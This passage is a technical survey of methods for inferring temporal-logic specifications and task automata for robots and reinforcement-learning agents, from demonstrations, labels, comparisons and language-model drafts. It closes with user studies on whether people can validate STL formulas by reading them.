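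The room is never clean in the demonstrations, which start with five units of dirt and end with one, so they violate "always room clean" at every step. The formula scores well only because the demonstrator brings the room closer to clean than a random agent does. It is a sensible goal for a robot, but if it were used to test which runs are acceptable, it would reject every demonstration.

The search was slow for problems of this size. With the action-based score, it took about 6 minutes on SlimChance and 9 hours on CleaningWorld. The time to evaluate one formula grows with the square of the number of states, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. Kasenberg and Scheutz also concede that a simple reward function could express the objective in both problems and that IRL would probably find it faster.

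### Success that chance would not explain

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues object that this method has to combine the environment with an automaton for each formula, which is slow even in an environment with two states. Their own method needs only two numbers for each formula: how often the demonstrators satisfy it and how often random actions do.

Let p be the probability that the demonstrator satisfies a formula and q the probability that random actions do. Knowing p does not determine how likely each individual run is. The principle of maximum entropy fills the gap by assuming nothing about the demonstrator beyond p. All satisfying runs then become more likely than under random action by the same factor, and all violating runs change by another common factor. Satisfying runs have a total probability of q under random action and p under the demonstrator, so their factor is p/q. For violating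 runs, it is (1 − p)/(1 − q). If random action produces a particular run with probability r, the demonstrator therefore produces it with probability

- r × p/q, if the run satisfies the formula
- r × (1 − p)/(1 − q), if it does not.

For n independent demonstrations, of which k satisfy the formula, these probabilities multiply. The values of r are the same whichever formula is under consideration, so they drop out of the comparison and leave

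score = (p/q)ᵏ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Nobody knows p, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate it as k/n. They treat all candidate formulas as equally probable before seeing the demonstrations, which makes the score proportional to the formula's probability afterwards. With ten demonstrations, some possible scores are:

| Demonstrations that satisfy the formula | Chance that random actions satisfy it | Score |
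|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10% | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 of 10 | 50% | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| 10 of 10 | 100% ("anything is allowed") | 1 |
| 8 of 10 | 10% | about 830,000 |

The formulas in the top two rows both fit perfectly, but the one that is harder to satisfy by chance is almost ten million times as probable. The method also tolerates some mistakes in the demonstrations. In the last row, a demanding formula that two demonstrations violate is still more probable than an easy formula that all ten satisfy.

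The calculation gives a formula and its negation the same score, even when only one of them is a plausible goal. Random actions satisfy the negation of the formula in the top row 90% of the time and the demonstrators never satisfy it, but it also scores 10¹⁰. To exclude such cases, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that a demonstrator does at least as well as chance, and they score any formula for which p is less than q as zero.

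The score rules out "anything is allowed", but it doesn't rule out formulas that are too narrow. A formula that accepts only the ten recorded runs might have a one-in-a-million chance of being satisfied at random, which would give it a score of 10⁶⁰. Only the choice of candidate formulas excludes it. The score also depends on the environment. On a map without lava, random actions always satisfy "never touch lava", so no number of demonstrations there can make that rule score higher than "anything is allowed".

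### Searching the candidates and recombining sub-tasks

Computing q is the slow part, because it amounts to counting satisfying runs. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compute it less often by using implications between formulas. If a stricter formula and a looser one fit the same demonstrations, the stricter one has a lower q and therefore at least as high a score. The search starts from "nothing is allowed" and moves step by step to looser formulas. It computes q only when a formula fits more demonstrations than each of the formulas just before it.

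The method was tested on the task with water, drying tiles and lava. The robot was given the rule "recharge and never touch lava" and had to infer the rest from five demonstrations. A small grammar over the four tile colours generated 930 candidate rules, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava". The search took about 95 seconds, computed q for 172 candidates and selected exactly the intended rule about drying off.

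The experiment was mainly meant to show that the robot could combine this rule with the one it already had. Joining two specifications with "and" gives 1 to a run that satisfies both and 0 to every other run. Adding two rewards has no such fixed meaning, because the resulting behaviour depends on their relative sizes and on the discount factor. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that because the robot can produce runs that satisfy both rules, an agent that maximises the combined specification must carry out both sub-tasks, but they did not train an agent to test this.

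A follow-up paper, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019), replaced the model of the demonstrator with one based on maximum causal entropy, in which the demonstrator cannot base an action on chance events that have not happened yet. A naive calculation takes time exponential in episode length. The paper reduces this to polynomial time by encoding the environment, unrolled over time, as a compact decision diagram.

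### Choosing clauses from a template

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, do without a model of the environment and restrict the form of the formula. A person lists the conditions that might have to hold throughout and the sub-tasks that might matter. The formula then joins, with "and", any number of clauses of these types:

- always A
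- if a sub-task applies, eventually complete it
- if sub-task A applies, do not complete B until A is complete.

The method learns a formula by working out which clauses belong in it. It uses Bayesian inference, multiplying each formula's prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that formula to compute a probability distribution over formulas.

The prior includes each possible "always" or "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues compared three priors for the order of the sub-tasks. One puts all the sub-tasks in a single sequence. Another splits them into separate chains, with no required order between chains. The last arranges them in trees, where a sub-task must come before everything below it on its branch.

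The likelihood assumes that each clause has a 50% chance of holding. A formula with N clauses has 2ᴺ combinations of clauses that hold and fail, and only one of them satisfies the whole formula, so each acceptable demonstration that satisfies the formula contributes a factor of 2ᴺ to its likelihood. Adding one clause that 20 demonstrations all satisfy multiplies the likelihood by 2²⁰, or about a million. This is the score of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues with a fixed guess of 50% per clause in place of a calculated q. The fixed guess makes the method easy to transfer between domains, but a clause that the environment makes trivial to satisfy raises the likelihood as much as one that takes effort. The penalty is set so that one demonstration that violates the formula cancels the support of four that satisfy it.

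The 2018 version learned only from acceptable demonstrations, but the later one can also use runs that a person has labelled unacceptable. A rejected run contains less information than an accepted one, since a formula with ten clauses can fail in 1,023 ways and the label doesn't show which one occurred.

Shah and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation where an agent visits up to five places and avoids threats. When they replaced the coin-toss likelihood with one that ignores the number of clauses, the method favoured simple, uninformative formulas that fitted everything. With the coin-toss likelihood, ten demonstrations were enough to make the true formula the most probable when the agent could visit the places in any order. When the agent had to visit four places in a fixed order, the chain prior recovered the exact formula from the larger training sets, but the tree prior still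 missed it with 30 demonstrations. Inference took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

In the dinner-table test, six people set a table 71 times while a motion-capture system tracked eight pieces of tableware and the people's wrists. The true rule was to keep the wrists away from a centrepiece, put every required piece in its place, and set down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With the chain prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had one extra clause, which required the fork to go down before the spoon. Participants happened to do this in all but four demonstrations.

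The abstract reports over 90% similarity between the inferred and true formulas, but the conclusion reports up to 90%. The measure divides the number of clauses the two formulas share by the number that appear in either. By this count, the table-setting rule has 12 clauses: one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the order of the plates and bowl. A formula with the extra fork clause scores 12/13, or 92%. A formula missing only the centrepiece clause scores 11/12, also 92%, although that clause is the only one about avoiding something.

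For the last test, Shah and colleagues simulated 24 air-combat training exercises, and an expert acting as mission commander judged whether each had met three objectives. Nobody had written the expert's criteria as a formula, so the researchers trained on 18 exercises at a time and predicted the expert's verdicts on the other six. They scored the predictions by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect predictions.

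| Objective | Inferred formula (chain prior) | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Gain and keep air superiority | 0.674 | 0.533 |
| Destroy the target on time | 0.712 | 0.533 |
| Lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft | 0.877 | 0.481 |

The neural networks learned only to predict the more common verdict, so they were a weak baseline. When Shah and colleagues fitted formulas to all 24 exercises, the scores rose above 0.9, but those formulas were scored on the same verdicts used to fit them. The formula for the third objective contained the right limit on losses. It also required the friendly side to release its weapons and shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters, which are unrelated to its own losses but often happened in the same exercises.

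### Learning from acceptable runs alone

Unacceptable runs, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, are often hard to collect. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns a formula from acceptable runs alone, without a model of the environment or a template. Among the formulas that fit every run and are within a set maximum size, it looks for one that is as strict as possible, meaning that no other candidate accepts a proper subset of the runs it accepts. Several formulas can meet this condition, and the algorithm returns one of them.

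The strictness requirement rules out "true", and the size limit prevents the algorithm from memorising the examples. In the lamp example, the algorithm chooses "always on" over "eventually on" because "always on" is stricter. With a larger size limit, it chooses "always on, and the run lasts at least three steps" instead, although the extra condition is an accident of the recording. The size limit therefore strongly affects what the algorithm learns.

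The algorithm starts with the formula "true" and uses a constraint solver to find another formula that fits the runs. If the new formula is stricter, it becomes the current best; otherwise, the algorithm generates an artificial negative example to rule it out. The algorithm stops when the solver finds no more candidates.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that, as Gold proved in 1967, no algorithm is guaranteed to eventually identify every automaton or formula of this kind from acceptable examples alone. If a guess is too permissive, no acceptable run will contradict it. Their own test illustrates the difficulty. They generated 10,000 acceptable runs from each of 12 common LTL patterns and limited formulas to size 10. The faster of their two algorithms found a formula at least as strict as the original for only five patterns. To save time, it looked only eight steps ahead when comparing formulas,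 so its result is not guaranteed to be as strict as possible.

They also applied it to simulated drone flights. One formula it found was that a change in yaw, the direction the nose points, always comes with a change in roll. That may just be how the aircraft turns. Without a model of the environment, the algorithm cannot distinguish the pilot's intentions from the effects of physics. The score used by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gives no credit for a regularity that holds whatever the pilot does, because random actions satisfy it too.

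### Explanations in plain language

A person can also supply information that the demonstrations lack. Gupta and colleagues built a tool called Janaka, which takes demonstrations and an explanation in English. A language model proposes five formulas, and the tool scores how well each fits the demonstrations. If none scores highly enough, Janaka replaces random parts of the best ones with blanks, and a constraint solver fills the blanks to improve the fit.

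In one example, the explanation says that a user who logs in stays logged in until they log out or the session expires. ChatGPT-4 began its formula with "eventually" where the explanation requires "always". The repaired version was

always (if the user logs in, then always (the user stays logged in until they log out or the session expires)).

The researchers gave this formula 4.25 out of 5 for expressing the original meaning, compared with 0.75 for the language model's formula. But the second "always" is a mistake, because if "log out" is true only at the moment of logging out, the formula forbids a user from logging out and staying away.

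The researchers judged 16 of the 17 final formulas sufficient to express the intended meaning, and repair had improved 12. Language models produced no useful formulas when they weren't given the explanations, and the solver timed out before finding any when it had no template from the language model. Adding demonstrations to the explanation improved the language model's formulas in 10 cases. Current language models are much stronger than ChatGPT-4 and may need the repair step less often.

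The test was also easier than learning from a real user. The researchers started from the true formula, generated the demonstrations from it and wrote explanations to match its logic. Many explanations follow the formula almost word for word and attach its letters to the corresponding phrases. A user who doesn't already have a formula in mind would probably give a vaguer explanation.

### Asking for labels and preferences

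People who cannot write a formula may still be able to judge examples. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a teacher labels runs as acceptable or not and, when able, answers questions in natural language. Each label rules out every formula that contradicts it.

Ameesh Shah (2026), in *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback*, adds questions about which of two runs is better, reasoning that people find comparisons easier than labels and make fewer mistakes with them. To infer a yes-or-no specification from the answers, he assumes that a teacher never prefers an unacceptable run to an acceptable one. If the teacher prefers run A to run B, the algorithm can discard every candidate that accepts B and rejects A. A comparison usually reveals less than a label, because both runs may be acceptable or both unacceptable.

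Ameesh Shah tested this on the same drying rule. The algorithm was given the rule about lava and recharging and had to learn the drying rule as an automaton. It takes into account a penalty for each type of question, and the experiment gradually raised the penalty for labels. On average, avoiding one label took about two extra comparisons. A standard algorithm that uses no comparisons needed 11 labels. When labels were penalized four times as heavily as comparisons, Shah's algorithm needed fewer than 11 labels but more questions in total.

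The number of questions rises quickly with the size of the automaton. In another test, the rule limited how many zeros could appear in a row, and each label counted as much as eight comparisons. Learning a three-state automaton took about 5 labels and 34 comparisons, and learning a six-state one took about 24 labels and 219 comparisons. The algorithm can detect and discard contradictory answers, but it then needs more questions.

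The teacher in all these experiments was a program. It could also check a proposed automaton against the true one and supply a run on which they differed. A person who cannot write the specification could find such a run only by noticing a mistake. The experiments therefore measure how many labels the comparisons can replace, but not whether people would find the process easier or more accurate.

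### What the methods need in advance

All these methods need a set of predicates and a labelling function. Their other requirements differ:

| Method | Model of the environment | Allowed specifications | Information from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | Yes | LTL formulas beginning with "always" | Demonstrations |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | Yes | A fixed pool, with known implications between formulas | Demonstrations |
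| Shah and colleagues | No | Clauses from a template, with a list of sub-tasks | Demonstrations, with labels if some are unacceptable |
| Roy and colleagues | No | LTL formulas up to a maximum size | Acceptable runs |
| Gupta and colleagues | No | LTL formulas, with templates from a language model | Acceptable runs and an explanation |
| Ameesh Shah | No | Finite automata | Labels, comparisons and corrections |

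The predicates can contain much of the formula to be inferred. Without a predicate for drying tiles, none of these methods could express the rule about drying off. In the dinner-table test, the predicate for each piece of tableware already included its correct position on the table, so the algorithm only had to learn which pieces to place and in what order. In the air-combat test, one predicate was that friendly losses had stayed below 25%, which is almost the whole of the third objective, the one on which the inferred formulas did best.

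## Learning a task as an automaton

An automaton has a separate state for each stage of a task. Recordings of behaviour show where the agent was, which predicates held and when it received a reward, but not which stage it had reached. An algorithm that learns an automaton therefore has to infer the stages from these recordings.

*Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a house laid out as a five-by-five grid. The agent has to collect coffee for a guest on the couch, serve it, turn on the television and go upstairs, in that order. It receives a reward only when it has done all four. The task automaton therefore has five states, which can be named Start, Coffee, Served, TV and Done. The agent begins without knowing the automaton or the effects of its own actions, and no expert shows it what to do.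 It explores at random and records what happens, and from these records the method recovers the objective that the environment already rewards.

### Progress as a hidden state

With 25 tiles and 5 stages, the product of the house and the task automaton has 125 pairs, such as (tile by the couch, Coffee). The agent sees the tile and the reward but not the stage. Under a fixed exploration policy, the system is therefore a hidden Markov model, in which observations depend on an unobserved state.

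Abate and colleagues fit the model with the Baum-Welch algorithm. The algorithm starts with a guess at the transition probabilities and calculates how likely each stage was at each step of each episode, given what happened before and after that step. For example, if an episode ends with a reward on the stairs, the agent was probably in the TV stage just before. The algorithm then re-estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions, weighted by the stage likelihoods. It repeats both calculations until the estimates stop changing.

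Because the result depends on the initial guess, Abate and colleagues first fit the map by itself, then make one copy of it for each stage, with a tiny probability of moving between copies. Fitting the full model then shows where the copies connect. For instance, stepping on the coffee tile takes the agent from the Start copy to the Coffee copy. Someone has to guess the number of stages, but guessing too many only produces duplicates, which are easy to spot.

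### From 125 pairs to five states

The fitted model still mixes the task with the map. Abate and colleagues separate them with a method they call cone lumping. Suppose the agent can step from one pair onto either of two plain floor tiles. Both steps have the same label, "nothing here". A deterministic automaton responds only to labels, so both steps must lead to the same stage, and the algorithm merges the two resulting pairs. It repeats this until no pairs are left to merge.

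The standard way to make such a model deterministic can take time exponential in the number of pairs, or up to 2¹²⁵ steps for 125 pairs. Cone lumping takes at most cubic time, or about two million steps for 125 pairs. It took 0.43 seconds in the coffee example.

### Separating the task from the map

The merged automaton can still contain conditions that come from the map. If a doormat covers every approach to the stairs, every successful run crosses the mat, and the automaton may list it as a stage between turning on the television and going upstairs. Abate and colleagues call this environmental bias. They prove that in general no algorithm can guarantee that it has found the true automaton, even when given the exact map and combined model.

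The algorithm looks for the automaton that uses the fewest labels. To test whether a label is needed, it merges any two states connected by an edge with that label, then checks whether the smaller automaton still classifies every recorded run correctly. Without the doormat label, the automaton still accepts every run that earned the reward and rejects the others, so the algorithm removes that label. This step took 0.8 milliseconds.

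But suppose the owner does want the agent to wipe its feet before going upstairs. The recorded runs and rewards would be the same, so the algorithm would drop the mat from the automaton here too. In another house, where the mat lies in a corner, that automaton would still suit an owner who doesn't care about the mat, but it would be wrong for this one. Preferring fewer labels is a reasonable guess, but only experience in a house where the agent can avoid the mat would show whether the mat is part of the task. Learned reward functions have the same problem, and varied environments help there for the same reason.

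The check also removes a label only if it matters nowhere in the task. If the agent must wipe its feet on the mat when it comes in, and later crosses the mat only because it is in the way, both stages remain in the automaton. Abate and colleagues suggest looking for labels that completely surround another label and testing those separately.

A different problem arises when the map rules out some orders of events. Suppose the task is to fetch coffee and a newspaper, in either order, but the only way to the newspaper is past the coffee machine. No run collects the newspaper first, so the data contain no evidence about what should happen then. The algorithm may treat the missing transition as a failure or leave the agent in the same stage. Both automata work perfectly in this house, but not in one where the agent can reach the newspaper first. The first automaton forbids collecting the newspaper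 before the coffee. The second ignores the newspaper until the agent has coffee, so an agent that already has the newspaper will go back for it after getting the coffee.

Both kinds of bias have occurred in experiments. In *Learning and planning with logical automata*, Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) learned automata from demonstrations in several grid worlds. In a driving task, the intended rules were to reach a goal, avoid obstacles, prefer the right lane and stop at red lights until they turned green. Since every demonstration passed a green light on the way to the goal, the learned automaton included the green light as a required stage. On a road without traffic lights, it would never register that the car had arrived.

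In a dungeon with four keys and four doors, the intended rule was that each door stays off limits until the agent has its key. The layout allowed only one order, and the algorithm learned that order as a fixed sequence: key A, door A, key D, door D and so on. Araki and colleagues point out that these rules are still valid and easy to read. However, the sequence could be impossible to follow in a dungeon with a different layout.

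### Speed, and an untested claim about transfer

The usual alternative is to use a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a large logical formula true. The formula encodes the question of whether an automaton with a certain number of states can fit every recorded run. Abate and colleagues compared learning times on the same recordings:

| Grid | States in the automaton | Hidden Markov model | SAT-based method |
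|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 26 seconds | 64 seconds |
| 3 × 3 | 4 | 6.4 minutes | 5.1 hours |
| 3 × 3 | 5 | 1.5 hours | stopped after 42 hours |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 19 hours | not reported |

The hidden Markov model was faster each time, and it also learned a model of the map. However, the SAT-based algorithm in the comparison dates from 1972. Abate and colleagues also tried five other implementations, but all five failed on the smallest problem. Their own method also slows down quickly, with each extra state multiplying the time by about 14 on the smallest grid.

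Random exploration also limits the method. Abate and colleagues made the episodes long enough for the agent to complete the task by chance in 20% to 50% of them. That is practical with 25 tiles, but a random agent would hardly ever complete a long task in a large building.

Abate and colleagues argued for transfer but did not measure it. They expect that after a small change to the house or the task, the algorithm could start from the old model and relearn only the affected part. For example, they say the old automaton would still apply if the carpets were removed from a small grid. In their experiments, they recorded how long learning took, but did not train a policy with a learned automaton or move one to a new map.

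### Asking the environment questions

An agent can also test specific sequences of events instead of waiting for them to come up. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu et al., 2020) adapts L\*, a standard algorithm that learns an automaton by questioning a teacher. L\* asks whether a particular sequence belongs to the target set and whether a proposed automaton is correct, and the teacher supplies a counterexample if the automaton is wrong. L\* treats two histories as leading to the same state if every continuation it has tried gets the same answer after both. On the grid with water and drying tiles, "water" and "floor, water" lead to the same state because in both cases the agent must dry off before recharging.

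Xu and colleagues have the agent find the answers itself. To learn which rewards follow a given sequence of events, the agent trains with a temporary reward of 1 for each event completed in order. If it hasn't completed the sequence after 500 episodes, it records a provisional "no", which it corrects if the sequence occurs later. To test a proposed automaton, the agent trains on the task as that automaton describes it until the environment gives a reward that differs from the automaton's output, and that run becomes the counterexample.

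This does not remove environmental bias. If the map makes a sequence impossible, the agent never completes it, so the answer stays "no", as it would for a sequence that earns no reward. The proof that the method eventually learns the right automaton covers only sequences that can occur in the environment.

The experiments used two grid worlds with noisy movement. One was a 9-by-12 office with three tasks, such as visiting places a, b, a and c in order. The other was a 21-by-21 crafting game, where the agent had to gather materials in order and take them to a workbench to make a hammer or a spear. Xu and colleagues compared their method with two that also infer reward machines during training and with a standard algorithm that received a history of past states. On four of the five tasks, only their method reached an optimal policy within the training time. Their method took about 200,000 steps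 on the easiest office task and 1.8 million on another.

On the hardest office task, their method took about 4 million steps and one competitor took about 4.5 million. The paper's introduction says that their method is 88.8% faster at worst, but 4 million is 89% of 4.5 million, so the method saved only about 11% of the steps on this task. The proof also doesn't apply to these experiments. It requires episode lengths that grow exponentially with the number of tiles, to more than 10³² steps for the office, but the experiments used episodes of 200 to 800 steps.

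### Automata with probabilities and weights

Demonstrations of a task often complete its steps in several acceptable orders, some more common than others. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) record both the orders and how common they are. They use a clustering algorithm to find arrangements that recur in the demonstrations, such as "the red block is in its place", and treat these as sub-goals. Each state of the automaton stands for the set of sub-goals completed so far. Each edge out of a state completes one more sub-goal, and its probability is the share of demonstrations reaching that state that then took the edge.

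Because states are sets, the automaton can accept orders that nobody demonstrated. If one person places the blocks in the order red, yellow, green, blue and another in the order yellow, red, blue, green, both pass through the state "red and yellow placed". The automaton therefore also accepts red, yellow, blue, green.

In one test, a real robot arm had to build two stacks of two blocks. The algorithm used nine demonstrations to learn an automaton that allows all six orders in which each bottom block is placed before the one on top of it. The robot normally follows the automaton's most probable edge. When the camera could not find the yellow block, the robot placed other blocks first, whereas a fixed sequence would have left it waiting.

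The method is fast. Baert and colleagues tested it on tasks with up to 12 sub-goals, and learning time grew in proportion to the number of sub-goals. A SAT-based method timed out on tasks with more than three sub-goals, and Roy and colleagues' algorithm, which learns LTL formulas from acceptable runs, failed to find the right formula even for simple tasks.

The algorithm is fast because it restricts what the automaton can represent. It counts each sub-goal only once per demonstration, so the automaton cannot represent a task that requires the same sub-goal twice. It also records only what people achieved, so the automaton cannot represent a prohibition. The algorithm could not have learned the rule about drying off before recharging, since the robot may get wet and dry off any number of times. A person also has to choose which features can define a sub-goal, such as the coordinates of each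 block. *LATMOS* (2025) aims to avoid this preparation by learning the task model from the robot's observations instead of hand-made symbols.

People can also supply comparisons instead of demonstrations. *Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks* (2025) asks people which of two robot behaviours they prefer and uses the answers to build a weighted automaton. This automaton combines numbers on its transitions into a score for the whole run, so it can express degrees of preference. It tracks the agent's progress and provides extra rewards along the way. In a small grid world, with feedback from real people, agents learned ordered tasks that they did not learn otherwise.

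### Reward machines written by language models

Another option is to describe the task in words. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a written description of a task and a picture of the environment. The model wrote a reward machine, Python code for the labelling function and a short instruction for each state, such as "pick up the blue key". A second model criticised the draft over several rounds, and a person could approve or correct it. During training, the policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so it can use what it learned about one key when fetching another.

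They tested this on grid worlds with locked doors, a Minecraft-like game and simulated robot arms. On three hard grid tasks, their agent earned nearly the maximum reward. A standard agent, an agent with an exploration bonus and a language model acting directly all made no progress. In the Minecraft-like game, the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. An agent trained with the generated reward machine consistently completed the whole sequence, while an agent rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress.

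These results show that the generated machines make learning easier, but not that they specify the right objective. In the grid tasks and the game, the environment already rewarded success, and the reward machine added rewards for intermediate steps. If the environment did not reward success, nothing in training would reveal that the language model had misunderstood the task. Creus Castanver and colleagues also had several open models write reward machines for 1,000 tasks and found that larger models made fewer mistakes, but another language model did the judging. They report that the machines were easy to read and modify in practice, but they did not test this on users.

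### Editing the automaton

Editing an automaton means changing where an edge leads, what its label is or which states are accepting. The coffee automaton allows all three kinds of edit:

- **Edge:** add an edge from Served to Done for going upstairs, and the television becomes optional.
- **Label:** change "coffee" to "tea" on the edge out of Start, and the agent has to bring tea.
- **Accepting state:** make Served the accepting state, and the task ends when the guest has the coffee.

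Whether an edit also changes the agent's behaviour depends on how the agent uses the automaton. Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *Learning to Plan with Logical Automata*. Their program learns a table of automaton transitions from demonstrations and plans by computing the value of every combination of position and automaton state. Because the planner uses the table, an edit can change the behaviour without new demonstrations or retraining. In this version, a program supplied the learner with the current automaton state at every step of training, so the learner did not have to discover the stages. The 2021 version did not need this information.

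In one task, a robot packs a sandwich or a burger into a lunchbox and then packs a banana. To have it pack the banana first, the researchers made these changes:

| Current state | Item picked up | Next state before | Next state after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Sandwich or burger | Holding first item | Start |
| Start | Banana | Start | Holding first item |
| First item packed | Sandwich or burger | First item packed | Holding second item |
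| First item packed | Banana | Holding second item | First item packed |

A person would describe this as one change, but it involves six entries, counting the sandwich and the burger separately. Missing one can produce a different task. For example, if the banana still led onwards from "First item packed", the robot could pack two bananas where more than one was available.

In 1,000 simulated runs, the edited program packed the lunchbox in the new order 95% of the time, compared with 89.8% for a program trained on that order from the start. Two other edits were meant to make the robot choose only the sandwich or only the burger, and it always chose the right one. For those edits, Araki and colleagues reported only which item the robot chose, not how often it finished packing.

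As a control, they trained a neural network that learned the same kind of table but did not use it for planning. On the lunchbox task it predicted the next automaton state with 100% accuracy, so its table described the task as well as the other program's. After the same edit, it packed the banana first in only 1.1% of runs and mostly carried on with the old task. A learned automaton can therefore describe the demonstrations correctly without influencing what the agent does.

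The edits also worked on a real robot arm, which succeeded in 57 of 60 trials with edited lunchbox rules and in 18 of 20 with the original rule. In four of the five failures, the banana slipped out of the robot's hand, and in the other, the program planned a bad path. In the 2021 paper, the researchers also edited a task in which the robot checks whether a cabinet is locked and, if so, fetches a key. To make the robot fetch the key before checking, they had to change entries in three states. The edited version succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, and all three failures were mechanical.

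Editing an automaton can also correct unsafe behavior learned from demonstrations. One driving automaton, learned from people who sometimes ran red lights, had a 10% chance of staying in its normal driving state at a red light and a 90% chance of entering the waiting state. In 1,000 simulations, the car ran 9.88% of red lights. After the researchers changed the probabilities to 0% and 100%, it ran none.

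That correction was simple because the automaton had a separate state for waiting at a red light. The 2021 driving automaton would be harder to correct. According to Araki and colleagues, the car waits at red lights because it needs a green light before it can reach the goal. Deleting this false requirement would also remove the car's main reason for stopping at red.

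## Whether people can check a specification by reading it

Araki and colleagues could tell that the green light was a false requirement because they already knew the intended rules. Advocates of learned specifications hope that other people will catch such mistakes by reading a formula or automaton and comparing it with what they want. Researchers have tested this for temporal logic formulas, with discouraging results.

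### Understanding, predicting and validating

A person can understand the symbols in a formula without being able to predict which runs it allows. Validating the formula is harder, because the person also has to decide whether all those runs are acceptable.

Suppose a robot has to bring a cup to a table within 20 steps and stay out of the kitchen the whole time. An algorithm learns the formula "eventually[0,20] (cup on table) and always[0,15] (not in kitchen)". Anyone who knows the notation can follow this formula, but it also allows the robot to deliver the cup at step 10 and drive into the kitchen at step 18. A reader who pictures only a sensible delivery will miss this, because good runs, however many, can't rule out a bad run that also satisfies the formula. Finding one such bad run is enough to prove the formula wrong.

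Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, cite an older test of students learning Z, a formal language for describing software. The students interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. Siu and colleagues also quote an STL formula that an algorithm learned from data. If z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, the formula requires v to be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490. Otherwise, it requires y to be below 10.54 at some moment from 473 to 491. A reader can easily put the formula into English but can't tell from it whether 1.69 is the right number.

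Verification cannot show whether a specification matches what a person meant. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, a system that translates a person's instructions into LTL and plans a robot's behaviour from the result. The plan is correct only relative to the translated formula, the objects the system matched to the person's words, and the system's model of the robot's actions. A person has to inspect the formula and a map of the matched objects to find out whether the system interpreted the instructions correctly.

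### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues first checked what evidence researchers had for calling temporal logic interpretable. They searched an academic database for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed formal specifications are interpretable. Three cited relevant social science, but none used it in designing their methods. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

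For their own experiment, Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups. The participants judged specifications for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and an STL specification for blue's plans, and chose one of three answers:

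- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because blue can satisfy it and still lose.

The specification was shown as a formula in some cases, as indented English text in others and as a decision tree in others. Participants were first introduced to the notation and answered practice questions with feedback, and they earned extra money for correct answers.

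On average, participants answered 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, an accuracy of 45% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33%. Half of the cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would give about 50%.

Participants were also biased towards approval. They approved specifications more often than not, both when the specification was valid and when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved rule permits a failure.

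The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text. The complexity of the specification had no significant effect either, but all the specifications were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, though the rank correlation was a modest 0.279.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were more confident when they were right, but only by about 0.09 standard deviations. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident on average, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

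### Asking people to build examples

If people approve bad specifications because they don't consider enough plans, making them work through some plans might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with a similar game. It also lists the paper by Liu and colleagues, where the pedestrian-crossing formula comes from, among those that claim interpretability without evidence from people.

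In their game, the blue player has to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of any red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid. A control group only gave answers, while the other two groups first had to draw runs on the grid. They had to draw three winning runs that satisfied the specification to call it valid, or one losing run that satisfied it to call it invalid. In one of these groups, a program rejected any run that didn't satisfy the specification, while the other group received no feedback.

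| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, and the three groups did not differ significantly. But the analysis included only 13 to 15 people per group, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of five or ten percentage points. All three groups did better than chance, but Hurley and colleagues consider 60% to 70% accuracy unacceptable for most practical uses.

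The exercise may have helped so little partly because an invalid specification usually allows winning runs as well as losing ones. A participant could follow the instructions perfectly, draw three correct winning runs and still approve an invalid specification. The results in the group without feedback fit this explanation. When the specification was valid, correct answers were more likely than wrong ones to come with runs that satisfied it, and the reverse was true when it was invalid.

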